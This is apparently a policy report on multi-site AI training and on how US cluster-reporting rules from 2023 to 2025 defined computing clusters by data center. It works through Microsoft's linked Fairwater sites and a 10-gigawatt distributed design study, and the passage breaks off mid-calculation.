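# Multi-site AI training and compute thresholds that count by data center

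## Why regulators count computing power by site

Multi-site AI training means training one AI model in several distant data centers at once. For years developers had little reason to do this, and they put their chips in one building or a few adjacent ones. Some rules and proposals for overseeing advanced AI are based on that practice. They count computing power, or "compute", one site at a time, and require the owner of any data center or computing cluster above a set capacity to register it or report it to a government. A developer that spreads its training over several sites could therefore use a great deal of compute without owning or renting any site large enough to report.

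### Training runs and their size

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little as the model processes data. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model from data.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Multiplying two numbers, for example, is one FLOP. Hardware speed is measured in operations per second, or OP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion OP/s. At that speed, the chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

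In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed that goes into the training itself "utilization", and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts it at 40% to 70% for the largest language models. Four numbers then give the size of any run:

size of run (FLOP) = number of chips × peak OP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

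*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model and used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 41% utilization, each chip delivered about 4 × 10^14 OP/s, and all of them together delivered about 6.6 × 10^18 OP/s. If every chip had worked from start to finish, the run would have taken 67 days, compared with about 3,000 years on a single H100.

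Training uses many chips both to save time and because the model is too large for one chip's memory. Its 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Why the chips stood together

Meta divided the work at several levels. The eight chips in a server shared the arithmetic within each layer of the model, and sixteen servers in sequence each handled a different group of layers, so 128 chips together processed one stream of data. Meta then ran 128 such groups side by side, each training its own copy of the model, called a replica, on different data. Training several replicas this way and combining what they learn is called data parallelism. After processing its share of the data, each replica calculates a change to the parameters. During synchronization, the replicas exchange and average these changes and all apply the result, so that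 their parameters match again before the next step.

In ordinary training, chips synchronize at every step. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training across clusters, reports that Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). At the full batch size, Meta's chips processed 16 million tokens per step. Training at that batch size takes more than 900,000 synchronizations, or roughly one every six seconds for two months, and each involves about as much data as the model itself.

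Only a very good network can keep up. Meta's had links of 400 gigabits per second between chips, with delays of tens of microseconds, and it joined 24,000 chips inside one data center building. An ordinary business internet connection is hopeless by comparison. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a line with 10 gigabits per second and a delay of a tenth of a second could carry one round of updates within a second only for a model of up to 560 million parameters. Llama 3 is some 700 times larger. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing behind AI.)

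The levels differ, however, in how much delay they tolerate. Meta split the arithmetic within each layer only inside a server, where links are fastest, and ran data parallelism across the slower outer parts of the network, because replicas can do much of their communication while they compute. A developer who wants to spread a run across sites would therefore place different replicas at different sites. Dedicated fiber between sites makes this possible with ordinary synchronization. Low-communication methods, the best known of which is Google's DiLoCo, synchronize far less often and so can use much slower connections.

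### What a regulator gains by watching buildings

The case for regulating AI through its hardware starts with the fact that chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models and leave little trace. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that an authority can detect large concentrations of chips, measure their capacity and deny people access to them, and that only a few companies control key steps in making them. A site threshold, a rule triggered by the capacity of one data center or one cluster, relies on the authority's ability to detect and measure these concentrations.

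A small number of sites hold much of the world's AI computing capacity. In September 2026, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of it, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates that the record for one site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Epoch AI compares chips in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in 16-bit.

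Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify them in satellite images by their banks of cooling units, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Because the generators burn diesel, the owner normally needs an air quality permit in the United States, and the application often lists their number and power. A government with a reporting rule would get most of its information from owners, and could use satellite images to find those who fail to report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends a similar use of the images, as an independent check on public listings of uneven quality.

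The largest sites also take several times as long to build as a typical large training run takes to finish. They go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI notes in its work on power demand that many runs now last more than 100 days. A regulator who learns of a site when the ground is cleared therefore has a year or more before anyone trains a model there. Connecting to the grid can take even longer. In the United States, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. That delay gives the regulator more notice, but it also gives companies a reason to build several smaller sites where power is available sooner.

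These arguments are most persuasive for the largest sites. Epoch AI finds sites below about 100 megawatts much harder to discover, and it estimates that its database covers just under half of global capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%. Some Amazon buildings that can house tens of thousands of AI chips show no obvious cooling equipment from above. Even when researchers have studied a site closely, they often cannot learn which company uses the chips or how many it uses.

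Training a frontier model doesn't always require a giant site. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilization, a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s. These would draw about 40 megawatts, assuming 700 watts per chip and as much again for the rest of the servers and the network. The largest runs need far more, but a regulator who looks only for gigawatt campuses would overlook sites that could produce an advanced model.

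### Site thresholds and run thresholds

Regulators can instead use a run threshold, a rule triggered by the total FLOP used to train a model, wherever the chips are. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 set one at 10^26 FLOP, along with a separate reporting duty for large computing clusters, which it defined by how many operations they could perform per second.

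The run threshold is clearly the better tool for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer who cuts the compute will, other things equal, end up with a weaker one. They admit that it is a crude proxy for risk. A site's capacity is an even cruder proxy because it shows what somebody could do with the hardware, and the same chips may be used all year to answer users' questions or run a hundred small projects.

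The advantage of a site threshold is that the computing capacity exists, or is visibly under construction, before a training run begins, and outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A run threshold can also give some warning, because developers can estimate the size of a run in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. But officials who doubt a developer's estimate can't check it by looking at a building. Heim and Koessler point out that the company that owns the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Officials must first know which company to ask, and they can find that in a register of large sites, which is the argument for having both rules.

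A site threshold can stand in for a run threshold, up to a point, because a site's capacity limits how much computing it can do in a given time. Suppose a government registers every site with 29,000 H100-equivalents or more. It then knows of every site that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on its own within 100 days at 40% utilization. A developer could stay below the threshold by using 10,000 chips for 290 days, but ten months is a long time in a field that moves this fast. With 10,000 chips at each of three sites, the developer could complete the same run in about 100 days without any site reaching the threshold, provided the links between the sites are good enough.

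### One organization or many

Two quite different groups are interested in training across sites, and the usual terms don't distinguish between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling it distributed training when one organization coordinates a run across several distant pools of chips, and decentralized training when many independent parties contribute the chips and no central body coordinates them. Its examples of distributed training are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, although neither company has said how far apart its data centers were. The closest examples of decentralized training are models of around 10 billion parameters that startups such as Prime Intellect trained over the public internet. By 2025 nobody had eliminated central coordination entirely, though some of the startups say they want to.

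Other writers use different terms for this distinction or don't make it at all. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* distinguishes "organizational" from "community-driven" decentralization and classifies Llama 3 as organizational, although Meta describes a cluster in one building. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls both kinds decentralized but treats them as separate problems. In this report, multi-site training is any single run carried out in several distant data centers, whoever owns them, and decentralized training is the special case in which many independent parties supply the chips.

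Training by one company across several sites differs from training by volunteers in who can report the total computing power to a regulator. A company that trains one model at four campuses pays for the links between them and can add up the total. If a government fails to learn that total, the wording of its rule is probably at fault and could be fixed. When hundreds of volunteers lend chips to a common project, each knows only a small part of the total, and there may be nobody the government can require to report it. Compute structuring is an intermediate case, in which a customer rents from several cloud providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. The customer knows the total but has a strong reason not to disclose it.

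*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in centralized, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile". How much this weakens site-based thresholds depends partly on what "data center" and "cluster" mean. Epoch AI uses "data center" for either a single building or a whole campus. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. By that definition, four linked campuses that train one model are one cluster, and a cluster rule already covers them. If "cluster" means chips in one place, they are four clusters, and each may fall below the threshold even though they train one model together.

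## The US definition of a large computing cluster, 2023 to 2025

The US government had to choose between these two meanings of "cluster" in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to define such a cluster, and set a temporary definition to use until then. The department never finished its definition, so only the temporary one took effect.

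Under the definition in the Federal Register (2023), a reportable cluster had a set of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". It also had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

### What each condition does to a second site

The co-location requirement decides nearly every multi-site case. If a company trains one model at two campuses 300 kilometers apart, the order treats each campus separately, even if fast fiber connects them. If one campus has 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s and the other has 0.6 × 10^20, the company reports only the first, and officials learn of two-thirds of the capacity used for the run. If both campuses are below 10^20 OP/s, the company reports neither. Sastry and colleagues also read the condition as requiring a single data center to house the cluster.

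The order's wording is ambiguous in two ways. It doesn't define "datacenter", so two buildings on one campus could count as one data center or two. Read literally, it also requires only that the cluster *have* a set of machines in one place. A lawyer could argue that a cluster spanning two campuses qualifies if some of its machines share a building, and that the 10^20 OP/s threshold applies to the whole cluster. But every cluster has some machines that share a building, so under that reading the co-location condition would exclude almost nothing.

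"Transitively connected" is a term from mathematics. If machine A has a link to B, and B has a link to C, then A and C count as connected even without a direct link. A definition for large networks needs this because servers communicate through switches rather than a separate cable between every pair. Without the co-location condition, one fast link between two campuses would have connected every machine at the first to every machine at the second. Because the order required co-location, machines at different campuses did not count as one cluster.

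The capacity condition depends on which chips a company has at a site, not on how much it uses them. A company could bring a cluster below 10^20 OP/s by dividing the chips between two sites, but not by leaving them idle half the time. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, predicted that the order would encourage some companies to build clusters just under the threshold. It compared them with Nvidia, which had designed chips just under the limits of US export controls.

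### How many chips, and how many days

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, counts an H100 at 990 trillion OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 OP/s. It needs about 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. The order doesn't specify a number format. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests 8-bit, at least for chips on which developers can train in that format, but a company with 60,000 H100s in one building could have argued that it was above or below the threshold.

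Morrison Foerster also arrived at about 50,000 H100s, but for a different reason. It used a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion OP/s per chip, which is Nvidia's figure "with sparsity". Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, and it doubles the speed only when half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern, which is rare in ordinary training. The Commerce Department later proposed counting capacity "without sparsity" and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but its proposal too did not specify the number format.

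That omission could have left it unclear whether the largest AI data center of the time was reportable. In September 2024, the largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. If its chips were H100s, its capacity was 0.99 × 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the threshold, but almost twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

To convert capacity into time, take a cluster of exactly 10^20 OP/s at 40% utilization. It performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second:

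10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 OP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

In 100 days, 29,000 H100s can reach the order's run threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s was about three and a half times their capacity, too high to cover a cluster of that size. Meta trained Llama 3 using about a sixth of 10^20 OP/s. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, accepts that the threshold would miss some clusters able to train frontier models, but argues that it is useful for identifying the companies that matter.

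In 2024 a developer could put 30,000 or even 90,000 H100s in one building and, if capacity was counted at 16-bit precision, stay below the cluster threshold and report nothing about the hardware. A second site became useful for staying below the threshold when a developer wanted more than 10^20 OP/s in total, for a larger or faster run.

### The proposal of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, first ran a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies would notify BIS every quarter of large training runs and large clusters, including any planned for the next six months. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

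The proposed text of the cluster definition, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the 10^20 OP/s but raised the link speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and removed the condition about co-location in a single data center. BIS gave no reason for removing the condition. It may have done so on purpose, since Google had by then trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers. But BIS also wrote in the notice that it "has included the technical conditions specified in E.O. 14110", which suggests that its drafters may not have seen the omission as a change.

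Lawyers who summarized the proposal for clients didn't point it out either. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) compares the two definitions but mentions only one difference, the higher link speed.

Without a co-location requirement, whether two sites form one cluster depends on the link between them, and the notice describes that link in two ways. The proposed regulation refers to machines connected by "data center networking" of greater than 300 Gbit/s. The request for comments, on the page before, refers only to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s. Mayer Brown quotes the first wording to its clients, while Paul, Weiss gives its clients the second in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*.

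A fast fiber link between two cities clearly counts under the shorter wording, but under the longer one a company could argue that such a link isn't data center networking. Engineers usually distinguish the network inside a data center from a wide-area network, which links sites in different cities or regions. If "data center networking" covers only the network inside a data center, two campuses still count as two clusters, and deleting the co-location condition changed very little.

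The history of the text supports the broader reading. The order required the machines to be in a single data center and to be connected by "data center networking". The first requirement would have been unnecessary if "data center networking" already meant networking inside one data center. The phrase more likely describes a grade of network, fast enough for the work that data centers do, wherever the cable runs. The broader reading is probably better, but a company that preferred not to report would have had a respectable argument for the narrower one, and only the longer wording would have become law. The proposed definitions section doesn't help, because it defines a large-scale computing cluster as a cluster of hardware that meets these same thresholds.

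### Two sites just under the threshold

Take one company with two sites of 0.9 × 10^20 OP/s each, by whichever number format the government uses. In 16-bit arithmetic that is about 91,000 H100s per site. At 40% utilization the two sites together complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 days, and in 100 days they can reach about 6 × 10^26. Whether the company has to report its hardware depends on the text and on the link:

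| Text | Sites joined by dedicated fiber well above 300 Gbit/s | Sites joined by a 5 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | No report: two data centers, each below 10^20 OP/s | No report, for the same reason |
| Proposed regulation (2024), "data center networking" | One cluster of 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s if the fiber counts as data center networking; otherwise no report | No report: the link is too slow |
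| Request for comments (2024), "networking" | One cluster of 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s, which the company must report | No report: the link is too slow |

Even with fast fiber, the company could dispute how to measure the link. A single 400 Gbit/s circuit satisfies the 2024 text as written, although the roughly 11,000 servers at each site would get only about 35 Mbit/s each if they all used it at once. A company that runs ten 200 Gbit/s circuits in parallel has five times the capacity of that single circuit but could claim that none of its circuits exceeds 300 Gbit/s.

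The 5 Gbit/s link can be fast enough for training across sites if they synchronize rarely. Sending the parameters of a model the size of Llama 3 over it takes about 22 minutes, and ordinary training would need an exchange every few seconds. But Kryś and colleagues report that low-communication methods often cut the frequency of synchronization by as much as a factor of 500. At Llama 3's pace of roughly one step every six seconds, 500 steps take 50 minutes, long enough for the transfer. At best, the 2024 text would therefore have covered a company that paid for fast fiber but missed one that used a training method suited to a slow link. Raising the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s made this slightly worse, because two sites joined at 200 Gbit/s would no longer count as one cluster.

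The example also assumes that the same company owns both sites. The proposed reporting duty applied to whoever acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster. If two companies own one site each and train a model together, neither possesses the whole cluster, and it is unclear from the text which of them would have to report it.

In these cases, a developer that did not report its hardware would still have had to report the model, because both the order and the proposal applied their threshold of 10^26 FLOP to the training run, wherever the chips were. With a gap in the cluster definition, the government would have missed only the earlier, separate report from the owner of the hardware.

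However, the same gap also weakened the run threshold for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who used their services to train large models. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the order's definition, including co-location in a single data center. A foreign customer who rented both sites in the example could have used 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that did not count.

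### The comments, and the end of the rule

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, and invited them on the technical thresholds in particular. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, came closest to addressing the multi-site problem. MIRI (2024) recommended that BIS collect information on cloud customers whose use stays below the reporting threshold, because it might reveal attempts to evade the threshold. That could have exposed a customer who rented two medium-sized sites for one training run. MIRI also recommended that owners describe the connections between chips in each cluster, but only clusters that already had to report would have been covered. MIRI didn't mention training across sites or the missing co-location condition.

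Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposed a national registry of large chip clusters. The proposal used the order's definition, including the single data center and 100 Gbit/s, so the registry would have restored the condition that BIS had just removed. Chaudhry suggested in a footnote that a capacity threshold of 10^19 OP/s might be more appropriate, because a cluster of 10^20 OP/s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 11 days at full utilization. With the lower threshold, each of the two sites in the example would have been reportable on its own, at nine times the threshold. The company would have needed about 20 sites to avoid reporting the same total capacity.

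Two of Chaudhry's other recommendations would have helped without any change to the definition. Under one, developers would report what hardware they used for each covered run, which would reveal the second site. Under the other, data centers would report the type and number of their chips, so officials could add sites together.

Industry groups were more concerned with the burden of quarterly reports. CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024), which represent technology and software companies, asked for a consistent method of measuring compute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, objected to compute thresholds altogether. None of these four raised multi-site training. The recommendations in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from IAPS, another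 research institute, do not mention it either. They deal mainly with who may report to BIS and how BIS should share what it learns.

BIS never issued the final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and Rahman still called it a proposed rule in May 2026. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which also ended the temporary definition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts the order as evidence that a government can run a reporting system based on compute, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade it. Since the proposed rule never took effect, no agency or court had to decide whether fiber between two campuses counts as data center networking.

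## Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites and the 10-gigawatt design study

In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network connecting two of its largest AI data centers, one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta, about 700 miles apart. Microsoft calls both sites Fairwater and says they can train one model together. The executive order had ended ten months earlier. If it had still been in force, officials would have had to decide what counts as one cluster.

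### The sites and the fiber between them

The Atlanta site, in Fayetteville, Georgia, began operating in October 2025. Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips*, notes that Microsoft has published neither a chip count nor a power figure for it, so outsiders have to estimate both. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the first two buildings used 321 megawatts for computing hardware, and that two more raised this to 636 megawatts in June 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the site has 304,279 chips, the figure in Rojas's title. These are Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Each has the computing capacity of about two and a half H100s, giving the site the capacity of about 769,000 H100s. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that one Fairwater GPU building uses about 300 megawatts and holds more than 150,000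 chips, which is nearly the same power per chip as in Epoch AI's estimates.

Although Microsoft announced the Wisconsin site first, it was the second to open. Lehr (2026) reports in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* that workers started bringing equipment online in April 2026 and that the center was fully operational by June. In *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Epoch AI estimates the site's computing capacity at 446,000 H100-equivalents and its power capacity at 369 megawatts. Epoch AI expects ten more buildings by mid-2028, which would raise the power capacity to 2,263 megawatts and the computing capacity tenfold. Microsoft gives 2028 as the date for only the second building, which Epoch AI expects a year earlier. The village board has approved plans for up to 15 more data centers there over the next decade.

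Microsoft has also taken over projects in Texas and Norway that developers had first linked to OpenAI, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Builds for Two Worlds* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes one of these, a 900-megawatt site next to OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft says that it already connects Fairwater to older supercomputers and that its network will eventually reach other AI data centers under construction across the United States.

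Microsoft calls the network its AI WAN, for wide-area network. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, it consists of 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it new and some acquired years ago and repurposed. Telecom companies usually count every strand of glass in a cable separately. If Microsoft does too, 120,000 miles would be enough for only about 170 strands between the two sites. Microsoft has not published the link's speed. ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters* reports that Microsoft has not named the equipment either, and mentions one candidate, a Cisco router that handles 51.2 terabits per second and is designed for distances of up to 1,000 kilometers.

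Atlanta's power supply is also unusual. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* explains that the local grid is reliable enough for the company to do without on-site generation for its AI chips. Outsiders looking for a site like this would therefore lack two of the usual clues, the rows of generators in satellite images and the air permits for them. Atlanta is still easy to see because of its enormous bank of chillers and large substation, but a smaller site with the same design would be harder to find.

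### How a run would use the long link

Fairwater has three kinds of network, each much slower than the one before it. Within a rack of 72 chips, each chip can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second. Between racks in the same building, each chip gets 800 gigabits per second, one-eighteenth as much. The third network is the fiber to the other site, which all the chips at a site share.

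A developer would therefore divide the work much as Meta did for Llama 3, keeping each layer's arithmetic within a rack and the groups of layers within a building. Only data parallelism would cross the long link, and each site would hold at least one full replica of the model. After each step, each site would add up the changes its own replicas had calculated and send the other site a single combined set, so the traffic between the sites depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips.

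For a model the size of Llama 3, each site would send 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 terabits, per step. If half of the Cisco router's capacity were used for the long link, the transfer would take a quarter of a second. Llama 3's steps lasted roughly six seconds, and the sites could send much of the data while they were still computing. Microsoft says that it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At 100 trillion, the transfer would take about a minute on the same router, so Fairwater would need many such routers in parallel and many strands of fiber.

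Extra fiber can't reduce the delay from distance. Light in ordinary glass fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer:

700 miles ≈ 1,130 km; 1,130 km × 5 microseconds ≈ 5.6 milliseconds one way

This is the time for a straight cable, and a real route would take longer. The delay is more than a hundred times that between chips in Meta's data center, but if the sites exchange updates once every six seconds, it adds only about 0.1 percent to the training time. It would make the kinds of parallelism that a developer keeps inside a rack far too slow. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, and chips that split the arithmetic within a layer usually exchange results at least four times per layer. With half of those chips in Wisconsin and half in Georgia, the signals alone would take almost three seconds for every pass of data through the model, and a single training step includes many passes.

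Because the sites differ in size, each would also need a different share of the data for both to finish at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta would take about 63% of every batch and Wisconsin 37%. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, points out that a delay in any part of the system leaves the rest of the chips idle.

Two sites can also work on one model without exchanging updates at every step. They can do this during reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned from a huge body of text in pre-training. The model produces many answers, software grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. One site can generate the answers and send them as text to the other, which adjusts the parameters and occasionally sends back a new copy of the model. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise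 of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes this division of labor for Fairwater and says that pre-training typically stays at one site. The article is weak evidence of Microsoft's practice, since it was written partly with an AI model and cites no actual run. But the arrangement makes technical sense, and it would still be one training run at two sites.

### What Microsoft has shown so far

Microsoft's announcements go far beyond its published results. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as an "AI superfactory" that can finish jobs in weeks instead of several months. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that the company had connected the two sites, but the Wisconsin site did not open until April. Before then, Atlanta could have trained a model together with one of Microsoft's older supercomputers, but a full-scale run across both Fairwater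 sites was impossible.

The only large Microsoft model whose training location is public was trained at one site. Microsoft AI (2026) released the model, MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. According to Microsoft's report, quoted in Lockwood's technical notes on AI supercomputers, the base model was trained on 8,192 Blackwell chips in one "logical cluster at one site". Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* identifies the site as Goodyear, Arizona. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the base model's 33.5 trillion tokens required about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the European Union's run threshold. Microsoft had little reason to use two sites for a run that needed fewer than 3% as many chips as Atlanta has, so its use of one site is weak evidence of what it would do with a run fifty times larger.

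Microsoft has not named any model that it or OpenAI trained across both Fairwater sites. Epoch AI considers OpenAI the likely main user, so such a run would probably be OpenAI's. In Microsoft's July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), Nadella discussed MAI-Thinking-1 and 88 new data centers in a year but did not mention a run across sites. Secrecy could explain this, because AI companies rarely publish how they train their best models.

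Microsoft's spending on fiber is indirect evidence of multi-site training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Patel took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across them. The spending shows that Microsoft expects heavy traffic between its sites, but that traffic may not come from synchronization, since fiber also carries copies of models, training data and users' requests.

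A test by Nvidia in May 2025 is evidence that training works over this distance. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia used data parallelism to train a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The model was nearly the size of Llama 3, and the distance was nearly that between the Fairwater sites. It is not known whether Microsoft has done the same at full scale, but it would be surprising if it could not.

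### Google, OpenAI and the meaning of "several data centers"

Google had already been training across data centers for some time, though probably over distances much shorter than those between regions, when Russinovich said in 2025 that "nobody's really run into" the need to train across regions yet. Transformer reports that Google trained the first Gemini model in several data centers, but doesn't make clear how many or how far apart, and Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind has used more than one campus. As of 2026, the distances are still unpublished for both Google's runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Kryś and colleagues count as distributed training.

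Epoch AI thinks the "several data centers" used to train Gemini 2.5 may have been several buildings on one campus. Google split the run by data parallelism, and Epoch AI suspects it used two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2 to 20 "pods", each containing 8,960 of Google's own chips. One pod has a peak of about 8 × 10^18 OP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so 20 pods have roughly 1.6 × 10^20, or about 0.4 × 10^20 per building if Google spread them evenly over four. The American order of 2023 set the threshold for a large cluster at 10^20 OP/s but left "datacenter" undefined. Under the order, 20 pods would have been reportable if the campus counted as one data center, but not if each building did. Two pods would have been under the threshold either way.

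Google also has campuses close enough together that an engineer might well use them as one. SemiAnalysis described two regions with such campuses in 2024, one in Ohio and one around the border of Iowa and Nebraska. In the second, Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth site about 50 miles away, and Google was upgrading the sites with high-bandwidth fiber. Fifteen miles of fiber delays a signal by only about an eighth of a millisecond. Epoch AI estimates that Papillion alone had the capacity of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, which made it the largest known AI data center for a few weeks. That capacity is above the order's threshold when measured in 8-bit arithmetic but below it in 16-bit. The order would have treated each of these campuses as a separate data center.

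### Why a developer would split a 10-gigawatt run

Although networks inside a building are much better, Microsoft put the second half of a supercomputer 700 miles from the first. Microsoft says it could not find enough land and power in one place. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov start from the same problem in a design study that Epoch AI published in October 2025. They ask whether a developer could carry out a training run with 10 gigawatts of power, about what all of Nvidia's AI chips together could draw at the end of 2024.

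American utilities would struggle to deliver that much to one address. The head of NextEra, the largest of them, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the country carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also worry about spending heavily on lines and power plants for a single AI company that might go bankrupt. A customer that uses a few hundred megawatts is easier to replace.

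Smaller amounts of power are available in many places, because utilities build the grid for peak demand and much of it is partly idle the rest of the time. The study cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that data centers could draw 76 gigawatts from existing capacity if they cut back for 22 hours a year. To find where such power might be, Sevilla and Troynikov looked for gas power plants that run well below their capacity. The largest they found, Rock Springs in Maryland, has nearly 800 megawatts to spare and produces only 2% of what it could in a year. They chose 23 plants in the eastern United States, each with between 307 and 779 megawatts of spare power, and imagined a data center beside each one, all connected by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber.

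Two pairs of the 23 plants are close enough together that a regulator could reasonably treat each pair as one site. By the study's coordinates, two plants in Georgia are about 300 meters apart, and two in New Jersey are about a kilometer apart. Each pair has more than 800 megawatts of spare capacity.

### The calculation

The 10 gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of Blackwell chips, 3.7 million chips in all, with a peak of roughly 2 × 10^22 OP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. In 100 days at 30% utilization, they could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the largest run at the time. Sevilla and Troynikov imagine a model of 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. They assume the entire run is pre-training with ordinary synchronization at every step. This is deliberately a hard case, because in practice much of the computing would probably go to reinforcement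 learning and generating data, which are easier to spread across sites.

How often the sites must synchronize depends on how much data they process in each step. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each step. The study puts this limit at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps:

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

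Sevilla and Troynikov allow the exchange between sites to take 5% of that, about a quarter of a second. The software divides each update into pieces and sends them around the ring in both directions, and each site adds its own contribution as a piece passes. With this method, each link carries about one copy of the full update in each direction, however many sites there are. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy is about 1.15 petabits, and the study gives every link a speed of 6 petabits per second:

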